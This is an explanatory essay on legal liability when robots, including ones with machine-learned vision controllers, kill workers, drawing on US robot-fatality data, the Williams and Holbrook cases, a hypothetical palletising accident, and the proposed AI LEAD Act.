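# Criminal and civil liability when a machine that learns kills a worker

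## The machines, the parties and the legal tests

When a machine kills someone at work, the law can respond in several ways at once. Prosecutors may charge the employer, one of its directors or an individual employee with a crime, and a safety regulator may impose a penalty. An insurance scheme pays the family a fixed benefit, and the family may sue whoever made or installed the machine. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for ordinary machines, whose fatal movements an investigator can usually trace to a missing guard, a wrong instruction or a person standing in the wrong place. A learned machine is one whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data. It can fail in a way that nobody who built, sold or used it foresaw, and many of the legal tests depend on what those people should have foreseen.

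### Deaths so far

Robots kill few workers. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 deaths in 26 years, fewer than two a year on average. Injuries of all kinds killed 5,070 American workers in 2024, according to the national total in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal Work Injuries in Pennsylvania*.

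The count of robot deaths is uncertain. In 2017 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency where Layne worked, gave a total of 61 for 1992–2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). That total is higher than Layne's, though it covers a shorter period. Definitions probably explain much of the difference. Layne points out that a robot has no unambiguous definition. Layne searched the census's short narratives for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and kept only the deaths in which reading the narrative confirmed that a robot was involved. No newer national count seems to exist, since NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024), a web page updated in October 2026, still cites Layne.

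Injuries are more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in American severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022, 54 involving stationary robots and 23 involving mobile ones. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019.

In at least 24 of Layne's 41 fatal cases, someone was doing maintenance on the robot. Of the 17 cases where the narrative gives the task, 12 involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* summarises a federal record of a typical case. In March 2018 a 63-year-old employee went into a robot cell to adjust a sensor, had the operator restart the equipment, and watched two full cycles to check the repair. During the third cycle the employee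 stepped into the area of one robot, which came down on the employee's head.

A death in South Korea in September 2026 happened in much the same way and involved a palletising machine, which stacks goods on pallets. 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, reported that a fault stopped the machine during a test at the Ottogi SF food plant. Staff dealt with the fault, told the workers to leave, and then restarted the machine without noticing that a contractor's employee in his forties was still inside, tidying goods on a pallet. He died four days later, and the police and the labour ministry opened investigations. The news report does not suggest that the machine had a learned controller.

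Most of the robots in Layne's cases also seem to have been of the traditional kind. The safeguards for those robots are old and well understood, and consist of keeping people out of the cell and cutting and locking off the power before anyone goes in.

### Programmed and learned control

A traditional industrial robot is fairly simple. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes an arm with motors and electronics that "strictly execute" the tasks engineers programmed when they built the line. An engineer programs the arm to go to a position, close the gripper, lift, and cut the power if the gate opens. If the arm then kills someone, an investigator can often trace the death to a line of code, or to the absence of one that somebody should have written.

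Nobody writes the rule by which a learned controller tells a carton from a person. The developer collects examples, such as photographs with the labels "carton" and "person", and runs a training procedure that adjusts millions of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs match the labels. Put formally, if f is the model, w its weights and (xᵢ, yᵢ) the n examples, training searches for the w that makes the average error

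(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where L measures how far an output lies from the correct label. The average runs over the examples that the developer collected and over nothing else. For a picture that resembles them, the output tends to be right. For a picture that does not, the model still produces an output, and nothing in the training forced that output to be sensible. The code that combines the picture with the weights can be entirely correct. A programmer could review every line and find nothing to fix, because the error lies in the weights, and nobody can read off from millions of numbers how the model will label a posture that was missing from the training pictures.

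A developer can freeze a model's weights before delivery so that the machine does not keep learning at work. The same picture will then normally get the same label every time, so a machine's behaviour can be learned without being random.

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how an unexpected change affects fourteen such controllers, using 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. Both runs in a pair were identical up to a chosen moment, when the researchers changed one thing in one of them, such as moving the target, shifting the camera or adding an obstacle. Every controller's success rate fell after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Depending on the controller, 20.8% to 56.1% of the tasks it completed undisturbed failed when the change was made. MolmoAct2, the best of them, dropped from 80.3% to 66.9%. Fast-WAM dropped from 43.4% to 0.3% when the change was sensor noise.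 Many of these controllers choose several movements at once and carry them out before processing another image, but processing images more often did not remove the losses.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a reason for one failure of this sort. A change of camera position cut a controller's success rate by 78.8 percentage points, to 9.8%. The controller had learned to work from a flat grid of image patches, so moving the camera put every object on a different part of the grid, even though nothing else in the room had changed.

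These are research models doing small tasks, and a dropped object is not an injury. But a controller can complete its task while behaving unsafely, as *SafeCasa* (2026) notes, so a long record of correctly stacked pallets is weak evidence that people near the arm are safe. Adding a second AI model to watch for danger does not yet solve the problem. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang (2026) tested whether three models that interpret images could tell when a robot was touching, or about to touch, a person or the things around it. The best score was 56% on a scale where 100% means no misses and no false alarms, and Wang calls the models "far from reliable".

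### The palletising example

An invented death makes it easier to compare one country's law with another's. It involves four companies. The developer trains a vision model on pictures of cartons, pallets and people. The manufacturer makes a robot arm and sells it with the model inside. The integrator builds the arm into a line that stacks cartons on pallets in a warehouse. The employer runs the warehouse and employs the technicians who look after the line. (The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, already separates two of these roles: as Posch explains, one part addresses robot manufacturers and the other addresses complete systems and their integration.)

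The line has no fence. The arm stops whenever the model labels something within reach as a person, so staff can clear a jam without shutting down the line.

Each of the four companies tests what it is responsible for. The developer tries the model on pictures not used in training and finds that it misses a person in about one picture in 1,000, mostly when the light is poor or the person is behind a pallet. The manufacturer checks that the arm stops quickly enough after it receives the signal "person". The integrator has people walk up to the arm and reach into its path 500 times, and it stops every time. The employer trains its technicians from the integrator's manual and runs the line for three months without trouble.

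Then a carton splits. A technician goes in, as the manual allows, and crouches to gather the spilled packets, facing away from the camera. The model labels the technician's back "carton". The arm comes down to pick up the supposed carton and crushes the technician against the pallet. No part has broken, no line of code is wrong and nobody has disobeyed an instruction. Engineers later find that the training pictures contained almost no crouching people, and none from that angle. None of the four companies had predicted this error.

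The integrator's record of 500 clean test runs would be an exhibit in any trial. If the model misses one person in 1,000, independently each time, the chance of 500 stops in a row is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. So a perfect record was the likely result even if the developer's figure was exactly right. The test runs also provide no evidence about how well the model detects a crouching person, because nobody crouched during them.

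### Four legal consequences

The technician's death could lead to four kinds of legal result, and what someone has to prove varies a good deal between them. In the table, "more likely than not" refers to the standard that American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence and British lawyers call the balance of probabilities.

| Result | Who bears it | What someone has to prove | Usual standard of proof |
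|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | A convicted company or person, through a fine or prison | Every element of the crime, often including serious carelessness | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Regulatory penalty | Usually the employer | Breach of a safety rule, whether or not anyone died | More likely than not for civil penalties, as in the United States; beyond reasonable doubt where the breach is itself a crime, as in Britain |
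| No-fault benefit | The employer's insurer or a state fund | That the death arose from the job | More likely than not, with no need to show fault |
| Damages | The manufacturer, the developer, the integrator and sometimes the employer | A defect or carelessness, and that it caused the death | More likely than not |

Of these, the family is most certain to receive the no-fault benefit, but it can be small. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,076 claims, only one of which was for a death. That claim cost $154,863, while the six claims for permanent total disability cost far more, at $677,737 each on average. One claim cannot establish what a death usually costs, and the study did not adjust for inflation, but a sum of roughly this size explains why families look for somebody to sue.

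In the United States, that somebody is seldom the employer. The injured worker or the family gets workers' compensation without proving fault, and in return loses the right to bring most lawsuits against the employer. This bar does not normally protect the other companies in the palletising example.

### The legal tests

The test that comes up most often is foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated the harm. It is part of ordinary negligence and influences most judgments about whether an employer took enough care.

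Safety statutes in Britain and Australia require employers to do what is reasonably practicable. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. A company must therefore put up a fence even if it would cost somewhat more than the harm it is expected to prevent.

Due diligence means taking all reasonable care to prevent a breach of the law. In some countries it is a defence to strict-liability offences, for which the prosecutor must prove that the prohibited thing happened but need not prove intent or negligence. The accused company then has to prove due diligence to avoid conviction. In other countries directors personally owe a duty of due diligence, and a director can break the law by failing to find out what hazards the business involves. If the employer in the palletising example were charged with a strict-liability offence and raised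 this defence, the outcome would depend on whether the manual, the training and the three quiet months amounted to all reasonable care.

Strict product liability is part of civil law and is separate from strict criminal liability, despite the similar name. It requires a manufacturer to compensate people for harm caused by a defective product, without proof that the manufacturer was careless. The worker's family must still prove the defect, and with a machine that learns, that could be the whole dispute. For example, the parties could disagree about whether a vision model is defective because it misses one person in 1,000. Foreseeability can still matter too. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, links design defects to the product's foreseeable risks. Some legal systems add a development risk defence, which frees a manufacturer from liability if scientific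 and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

An upstream duty is a workplace-safety duty on those who design, make, import, supply or install equipment. Where it exists, a regulator can take action against the integrator or the manufacturer without waiting for the family to sue. Whether the duty covers a developer who supplied only a trained model depends on how the statute describes equipment and its suppliers.

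The responsibility gap is the claim that, even under all these rules together, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed when a machine that learns does harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term in 2004. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) give a legal version of the claim in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*. They argue that courts can allocate responsibility as long as either the user controls what the system does or the manufacturer can foresee it, and that newer AI systems weaken both control and foreseeability. They also describe the opposite failure, in which blame falls on the nearest human, who had little real control. The researcher Madeleine Elish named this the "moral crumple zone". Their example is *People v. Riad*, in which the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter. In the warehouse, the nearest human might be a shift supervisor. Mukherjee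 and Chang propose making enterprises pay under strict or no-fault schemes, regardless of who was at fault.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that we don't need new rules, because general laws on harm, contract and crime have worked for earlier inventions. Dickinson adds that statutes aimed at one technology go out of date and favour the large firms that help to write them.

The palletising example partly supports both sides. Mukherjee and Chang have in mind systems that adapt to their users and drift into new purposes, whereas the arm has frozen weights and a single job, and they accept that a narrow purpose makes harm easier for a manufacturer to foresee. Workers' compensation is already no-fault, so the family gets its basic benefit even if nobody is to blame. Punishment and full damages remain open, and whether Dickinson is right to trust the old rules on them depends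 heavily on how judges apply foreseeability.

### How specifically to describe the harm

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends in good part on how it is described, as well as on the facts. If the harm is described as "the vision system will sometimes miss a person", it was plainly foreseeable, since the developer had even measured the rate. *A Cost-Effective Thermal Imaging Safety Sensor for Industry 5.0 and Collaborative Robotics* (2024) reports such a figure for a real detector, which missed people in 17 of the 1,057 frames that contained them. But nobody foresaw the harm under the narrower description "it will take a crouching person for a carton", because the developer had no pictures of such a case and the integrator had not tested for it.

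Courts faced this problem long before machines could learn. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp in, the vapour exploded and he was severely burned. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that this was enough for liability. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, the Court of Appeal in England ruled against an injured factory worker. An asbestos-cement cover had slipped into a bath of molten chemicals, and a minute or two later a reaction that no one then knew of threw the liquid over him. The court accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether the two decisions are consistent. In the palletising example, the family's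 lawyer would rely on *Hughes* and the developer's on *Doughty*.

One sensible way to choose between the descriptions is to ask what each defendant could have done. A light curtain cuts the power when anything breaks its beam. It would have saved the technician whatever label the model produced, and nobody needs to imagine a crouching person to install one. The integrator and the employer could have fitted a light curtain or insisted on switching off the power, so for them the broad description seems fair. The developer is in a harder position. It could have collected more varied pictures, so the description that matters lies in between, that the model will miss people in postures that its training pictures lack. By late 2026 a developer would struggle to call that unforeseeable, with results like those of Zhang and colleagues in print.

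Juries may not pay such close attention to the wording. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. This is one consultant's opinion, prompted by cyber incidents rather than deaths, but it is consistent with how accidents often seem foreseeable in hindsight.

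### What courts had decided by December 2026

No court is known to have ruled, by December 2026, on a worker's death that a learned controller caused.

The closest decision concerns a 2019 car crash in Florida that killed a 22-year-old woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. A jury found Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, partly responsible, and a federal judge upheld the $243 million verdict, according to the OECD's *US Court Upholds $243 Million Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The sum is more than 1,500 times what the Ohio scheme paid for its one robot death, though it covers two victims and measures something different. Neither victim was at work, so the jury did not have to consider an employer's precautions, a safety manual or a compensation bar, which would take up much of a trial over the technician's death.

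## A robot death in Michigan: suing the builder when the employer is protected

Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford employee in Michigan, was the first person to die in a robot accident, according to the Computer History Museum's *Robot Kills Auto Worker*. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals' opinion in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he went up to the third level of an automated storage area on 26 January 1979 to look into a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The museum dates the death a day earlier and says he was fetching a part from a bin. His family sued the maker of the system, a division of Litton, and argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. The jury took two and a half hours to award $10 million. Litton later settled for less and admitted nothing.

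Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout system was on. Levin's (1989) lead opinion for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* held that Ford owed Litton nothing, so Litton bore the whole cost regardless of any fault on Ford's part. Workers' compensation had replaced Ford's liability for injuries at work, and a manufacturer that was itself at fault could pass its loss to the employer only if the employer had expressly agreed to bear it.

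### The accident in zone 140

A robot killed Wanda Holbrook at the Ventra Ionia car-parts plant on 7 July 2015. She was 57 and had worked in the plant's maintenance department for 12 years, according to Food Manufacturing. The plant made trailer hitches for Ford pickup trucks. An affiliated company, Flex-N-Gate, had ordered the assembly lines from Prodomax, a Canadian integrator, and bought the robots for them from the manufacturer FANUC. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, the lawsuit brought by Holbrook's widower, federal district judge Hala Jarbou (2021) described how the line worked and what probably happened.

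The line had six enclosed zones with retractable walls between them. During production the walls were partly lowered so that robots could pass parts across. Robots in zone 130 placed hitches in fixtures in zone 140, the robots in 140 welded them, and a robot in zone 150 reached over to remove them. A worker who needed to enter a zone pressed a button outside its door and waited for a green light. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls, while the other zones kept running. The worker then had to hang a lock on the open door so that nobody could close it.

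On the day of the accident, a welded hitch sat crooked in its fixture. The robot from zone 150 could not pull it free and stalled, stretched across the lowered wall between zones 150 and 140. Holbrook shut down zone 150 and went in. The wall should then have risen, but the robot was blocking it. She needed to be in zone 140 to guide the robot clear with a handheld control panel. The procedure was to leave, walk round to the door of zone 140 and press the button there. She climbed over the wall instead, and nobody knows why. Because she had not pressed the button, zone 140 still had power, and the wall on its far side, towards zone 130, stayed down.

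The robots in zone 130 used sensors to detect whether a fixture was empty. The sensors were so sensitive that they could register a fixture as empty when its hitch had shifted by four millimetres or was merely rocking. After Holbrook moved the stalled robot, the sensors seem to have registered an empty fixture. A robot came in from zone 130 with a new hitch and crushed her head against the one already there. The robots in zone 140 then tried to weld the new part and burned her face.

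Within hours, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening any door shut down all the zones involved. If the line had worked that way that morning, the robot in zone 130 would have stopped when Holbrook opened the door to zone 150, before she reached the wall.

A programmable logic controller, an ordinary industrial computer, controlled when the robots moved and how much of the line stopped when a door opened. People had written its instructions, which lawyers could read after the accident, and no machine learning was involved.

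### What the employer paid

In January 2016 the safety regulator fined Ventra $7,000 for a serious violation after finding that the company was not using lockout when Holbrook went in. The penalty was civil; a criminal case against an American employer generally requires a wilful violation.

The compensation was also small. In a November 2020 opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, Jarbou recounts that Ventra paid the widower, William Holbrook, workers' compensation until April 2016. Ventra then stopped paying, on the ground that his wife had been acting outside the scope of her employment when she died. Holbrook complained to the state's compensation agency, and the two sides settled for $125,000, somewhat less than the $154,863 for the single robot death in the Ohio claims. Together, the fine and the settlement came to less than 4% of the $3.48 million the assembly lines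 had cost.

He could not sue Ventra for more. As Khoury explains in *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*, benefits are the "exclusive remedy" against an employer under Michigan's compensation statute, except for intentional harm. That exception is very narrow. The employer must have specifically intended an injury, or have actually known that an injury was certain to occur and wilfully disregarded it. In *Travis v. Dreis & Krump* (1996), a worker lost to an employer whose supervisor knew that a press sometimes cycled twice by itself. The Michigan Supreme Court reasoned that an intermittent fault does not make injury certain, and that it is not enough to show statistically that some share of exposed workers will be hurt.

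That reasoning would work against the family in the palletising example. Suppose the employer had read the developer's test report and knew that the model missed one person in 1,000. The employer would have known that, over enough encounters, the model was going to miss somebody, but not that it would miss this technician, so in Michigan the employer would almost certainly keep its protection. Employers can nearly always know only how often a learned controller fails, not when it will fail.

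Some other states make it somewhat easier to sue the employer. In Ohio, an employer who deliberately removes a safety guard is presumed to have intended the injury that follows. California allows a suit when an employer knowingly removes or fails to install a guard on a power press. Texas lets private employers opt out of the compensation system, and workers can sue those who do for negligence. States also differ on whether a manufacturer can make the employer contribute to the damages. Illinois allows it up to the amount of the employer's compensation liability, and New York allows it when the injury is grave, which includes death.

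Michigan law has also changed since Litton's time. Under reforms of the mid-1990s, a jury divides fault by percentage among everyone who contributed to a death, including an employer whom the family cannot sue, and each defendant generally pays only its own share. As a result, the family now bears much of the cost of protecting the employer, which fell on the manufacturer in 1989. If a family's loss is $5 million and the jury puts 50% of the fault on the integrator, 30% on the employer and 20% on the worker, the integrator pays $2.5 million. The employer's $1.5 million share goes unpaid apart from the workers' compensation benefits, and the compensation insurer can usually reclaim those from what the family wins.

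### How the defendants left

William Holbrook filed suit in March 2017. According to Courthouse News' *Work Robot Blamed for Michigan Woman's Death*, the complaint named Prodomax, Flex-N-Gate and three robot makers (FANUC, Nachi and Lincoln Electric). The court counted six defendants because FANUC's Japanese and American companies were both in the case. Holbrook had not specified an amount. Some press reports described a $75,000 lawsuit, but that figure is only the sum that a dispute between citizens of different states must exceed before a federal court can hear it.

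One of the robot makers got out of the lawsuit at little expense. Butler Snow's *It Wasn't Me* (2019), a law firm's commentary, describes how the parties agreed to an informal visit to the plant before evidence-gathering formally began. The company's engineer saw that none of its robots stood near where Holbrook died and said so in a sworn statement. The court ruled that a company whose product played no part in the accident had owed her no duty. FANUC left the case in June 2021 by agreement between the parties, and by September only Prodomax and Flex-N-Gate remained.

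Flex-N-Gate had tried to get out of the case a year earlier. It argued that if it and Ventra were separate companies, it could not be liable for what Ventra's staff did, and if they were one company, it was Holbrook's employer and the compensation bar protected it. Jarbou refused to end the case on that basis, because the widower had since found evidence that Flex-N-Gate's own employees took part in testing and reassembling the equipment. A parent company or affiliate can therefore be sued for its own mistakes even when the employer is immune.

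In the end Flex-N-Gate escaped by another route, which depended on whether a control program is a product.

### The program as a product

William Holbrook argued that the controller's program was not a product, although families usually want a court to call software a product so that they can bring a product liability claim. Michigan's product liability statute caps damages for non-economic losses, such as the loss of a spouse's companionship. The cap for a death started at $500,000 and has risen with inflation. Holbrook argued that whoever wrote the program had been careless in making the zones stop one by one, and that he could bring an ordinary negligence claim without a cap.

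Jarbou rejected this argument in September 2021. The Michigan Supreme Court had never decided whether software was a product, so she had to predict how it would rule. The statute defines a product to include "any and all component parts", and she thought an assembly line was plainly a product and the program that moves its robots a component of it. She also consulted a 1990 law dictionary, from shortly before the legislature passed the relevant wording, which defined "product" to include things produced by intellectual effort. She added that even if the program was not itself a product, it was part of the line's design, and the statute covers claims about design.

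The widower cited the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which defines a product as tangible personal property. Jarbou found no Michigan case relying on that definition and said the Michigan statute was broader. The widower also argued that Prodomax had supplied a service by programming the line after installing it. She rejected this too, because the statute's long list of production activities includes design, assembly, inspection and testing.

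The negligence claim therefore failed, and the cap applied. He could still avoid the cap by proving gross negligence, which in Michigan means conduct so reckless that it shows a substantial lack of concern for whether anyone gets hurt.

The ruling was a complete win for Flex-N-Gate. Both sides agreed that it neither manufactured nor sold the line, so product liability did not apply to it, and now negligence did not either. This seems odd, because Flex-N-Gate had commissioned the line and, according to the widower's evidence, helped to test it. In a warehouse with machines that learn, the equivalent would be a parent company that chooses the system for its subsidiaries and attends the acceptance tests.

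### The wall as proof of foresight

Prodomax had its own defence under Michigan law, which says a manufacturer is not liable for harm from misuse of its product unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. A judge, not a jury, decides whether it was foreseeable. Nobody disputed that climbing the wall was misuse.

Jarbou held that Prodomax could foresee the climbing because it had foreseen it. Its engineering manager had testified that the walls were there, even when lowered, to stop people from crossing between zones as Holbrook did. In zone 150, a raised platform stood right in front of the wall, leaving only 37 inches to climb. Prodomax objected that it had received no reports of climbing, and that no one could have expected a technician to do something so dangerous. Jarbou thought the wall was evidence against both objections, because its purpose was to stop people from crossing.

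The ruling removed one defence but left open whether the line was defective. Jarbou allowed that the line was perhaps "as safe as could be reasonably expected", and compared it with a chainsaw, which people misuse in foreseeable ways and which nobody can make entirely safe without ruining it. A manufacturer might complain that the ruling punishes it for installing a safeguard. That complaint has some force, but it overstates what the ruling did, and a company that had left out the wall would have faced a much simpler claim.

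Her reasoning applies fairly well to the palletising example. The integrator built an arm that stops for people, so it cannot deny that it expected people within reach. But Prodomax had to foresee only what a person would do, while the crouching technician's family would face an argument about foreseeing what the machine would do. The automatic stop does not prove that anyone foresaw the machine would label the technician "carton".

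### How the case ended

In the last known ruling, issued in October, six years after the death, Jarbou (2021) considered whether Prodomax had to pay for Flex-N-Gate's legal defence in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. Flex-N-Gate's standard terms included a promise to pay such costs, but Prodomax's did not. Which terms governed depended on whether Prodomax's 2013 price quotation was a formal offer, and she left that question to a jury.

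There seems to be no public record of what, if anything, William Holbrook received from Prodomax. *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, a list of the legal news service Law360's reports on the case, ends in September 2021 with Flex-N-Gate's exit. The case may have ended in a confidential settlement, as many such cases do, but the lack of later reports does not prove it. The case therefore provides rulings on what a plaintiff may argue, but no verdict on whether the line was defective.

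### What counts as a defective design

To win against Prodomax, the widower would have had to show that the design was defective, which American states define differently. The Restatement (Third) requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The older consumer-expectations test treats a product as defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect, and the plaintiff need not propose a better design. California uses both consumer expectations and a weighing of risks and benefits, but since *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) its courts have applied the expectations test only to products whose safety ordinary people can judge from everyday experience.

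Michigan courts weigh a product's risk against its usefulness to decide whether the manufacturer was negligent. LexPlug's *Prentis v. Yale Manufacturing Co* summarises the 1984 case that settled this, about a foreman and an erratic forklift. A later statute requires the plaintiff to show that a practical and technically feasible alternative was available when the product left the manufacturer's control. So a Michigan manufacturer that designed its machine with reasonable care should win, even though lawyers speak of strict product liability.

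The statute also gives weight to state-of-the-art evidence, which shows what was technically possible at the time. Courts in most states admit such evidence, and in some it is a complete defence. Prodomax could hardly have used it, because the alternative, treating several zones as one, needed no new technology and took a few hours. Its better argument would have been that stopping the whole line whenever anyone opened a door would reduce production too much.

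A jury might never have heard about those few hours, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars evidence of a repair made after an accident if it is offered to prove negligence or a defect. Without the rule, companies would hesitate to make repairs. A plaintiff can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible when the defendant denies it. Many federal courts also admit evidence of a repair made by someone who is not a defendant. If Ventra's staff changed the program, the widower could have argued for that exception.

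Plaintiffs can also lose because the safer design they propose would not have prevented the accident. In June 2026 a jury cleared Daimler Truck North America in a case about a truck without pedestrian detection. The company's lawyers describe the trial in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Shook Secures Trial Victory for Daimler Truck North America in Novel Case* (2026). The plaintiffs had announced that they would seek $365 million, but they asked the jury for $60 million after the judge dismissed their claim for punitive damages just before closing arguments. Daimler argued that no law requires such systems on commercial trucks and that, according to its tests, automatic braking would not have prevented this collision. It is hard to know which argument persuaded the jurors, because they do not give reasons and this account comes from the winning side. The plaintiffs wanted more automation, unlike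 those in the Tesla case in Florida, who wanted less.

### If the controller had been learned

Suppose that a learned vision model, instead of sensors, had decided whether a fixture on Ventra's line was empty, and had mistaken Holbrook's shoulder for bare metal. Her widower could have made the same case against Prodomax, that the line should have stopped when she opened the door. That argument doesn't depend on how the model works. The light curtain in the palletising example is the same kind of safeguard. For most families, the sensible course would be to argue that the line needed a safeguard independent of the model, because engineers can test that claim without explaining the model's weights.

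With this approach, the family sues the integrator. If the integrator has no money or no insurance, or if a jury puts most of the fault on the employer, the family will also need to sue the developer and show that the model itself was defective.

They might first argue that the wrong label is a manufacturing defect, though I would not expect this to succeed often. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, and the maker is liable however careful it was. On this argument, the model departed from its design because the developer intended it to recognise people and it failed to recognise one. But a manufacturing defect is usually understood to affect individual units, while every copy of a frozen model has the same weights and makes the same mistake.

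That leaves the design claim, for which the family needs an alternative design. The obvious proposal is a model trained on more pictures of crouching people. An expert could train one and run the picture from the day of the accident through both the old model and the new one. If the old model outputs "carton" and the new one outputs "person", the family has a persuasive exhibit.

The developer has a good reply, however. Training changes the weights as a whole, so the new model may make mistakes that the old one did not. Suppose that the old model misses 40% of crouching people and 0.1% of everyone else, and that the retrained one misses 2% of crouching people and 0.15% of everyone else. If one encounter in 100 involves a crouching person, the overall rates of missed people are

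old: 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.50%

new: 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.15% ≈ 0.17%

and the retrained model is about three times safer. If only one encounter in 1,000 involves a crouching person, the rates are about 0.14% for the old model and 0.15% for the new one, and retraining has made things very slightly worse. These figures are invented, but the difficulty is real. Whether the alternative is better depends on how often people crouch near the arm, and quite possibly nobody has counted.

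Both sides in such a case would rely on experts, and defendants often begin by trying to exclude the plaintiff's expert. The maker of an electronic craps table tried this in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, after a casino worker blamed failed gas springs for a hood that fell on the worker's back. Testifying about a neural network is much harder than testifying about a gas spring.

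Some rules would help the family. Courts in many states let a jury infer a defect from the accident itself, without proof of exactly what went wrong, when defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident and the evidence does not point solely to other causes. A crushing by a robot arm that is supposed to stop for people could plausibly qualify. William Holbrook pleaded a version of this idea, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), as a separate claim, but the court dismissed it because Michigan treats the doctrine only as a way to prove negligence.

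Rule 407 covers only changes made after the accident. Developers revise their models constantly, and if the developer had already sent other customers a version that recognised crouching people, the technician's family could show it to the jury. If that version existed when the arm was sold, it would also weaken a state-of-the-art argument. If the developer kept updating the arm after the sale, the parties would have to argue about when the product had left its control.

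*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a different kind of proof, in which courts examine features of an AI system as evidence of the human choices behind it. The system's safety architecture would serve as a proxy for the care its makers took. This may be useful for systems that plan their own work. For the palletising arm, it is much the same as the ordinary inquiry, because the most telling feature of the arm's safety architecture is that it depended entirely on one camera and one model.

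### Rulings and bills on AI as a product

A family suing a model's developer in another state might first have to show that a model is a product. Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) warned corporate clients about *Holbrook* but said it might be an outlier, because courts had largely held that software is not a product. The trend has since shifted a little. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed after a teenager's suicide. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

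A robot arm raises none of the free-speech questions that complicate chatbot cases, and it is tangible even if its software is not, so a manufacturer that sells the arm with the model inside will struggle to argue that it sold no product. The uncertainty matters most for a developer that supplied only the model. Under Jarbou's reasoning, the model would be a component and therefore a product, but her prediction concerned one state's unusually broad statute and does not bind courts elsewhere. The European Union has addressed the question through legislation.

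Congress might do the same. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would make every AI system a product under federal law. Parents can sue the maker of a faulty toy that hurts their child, and Hawley saw no reason to treat AI differently, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office. The bill's definition of an AI system covers static as well as learned methods of making decisions, so it might well include the program on Ventra's line.

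Several provisions seem to have been written with machines that learn in mind. The "design" of a system would include the choice of training data, the testing, and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. A developer would therefore find it hard to argue that labelling a technician as a carton was not part of the design because nobody intended it. In a claim for careless design, the plaintiff would still have to show a reasonable alternative design, unless the existing one was manifestly unreasonable, but could rely on an inference of defect from the accident. In a claim for failure to warn, the plaintiff would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

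The bill would also make developers strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system, even if they had taken "all possible care". That sounds like a large change from Michigan's negligence test, but it is unclear how large. The bill requires an alternative design for the carelessness claim, but does not explain how a court should recognise an unreasonably dangerous design without one.

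Families would have four years to sue, including over harm that occurred before the Act passed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the Act would override state law only where the two conflict. One of the first legal disputes would be whether Michigan's damages cap conflicts with a federal right to damages.

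The bill is still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*. At a hearing at the end of September 2026, Hawley promoted another bill, on liability for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that his support for regulation put him at odds with much of his party and with the White House. A House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

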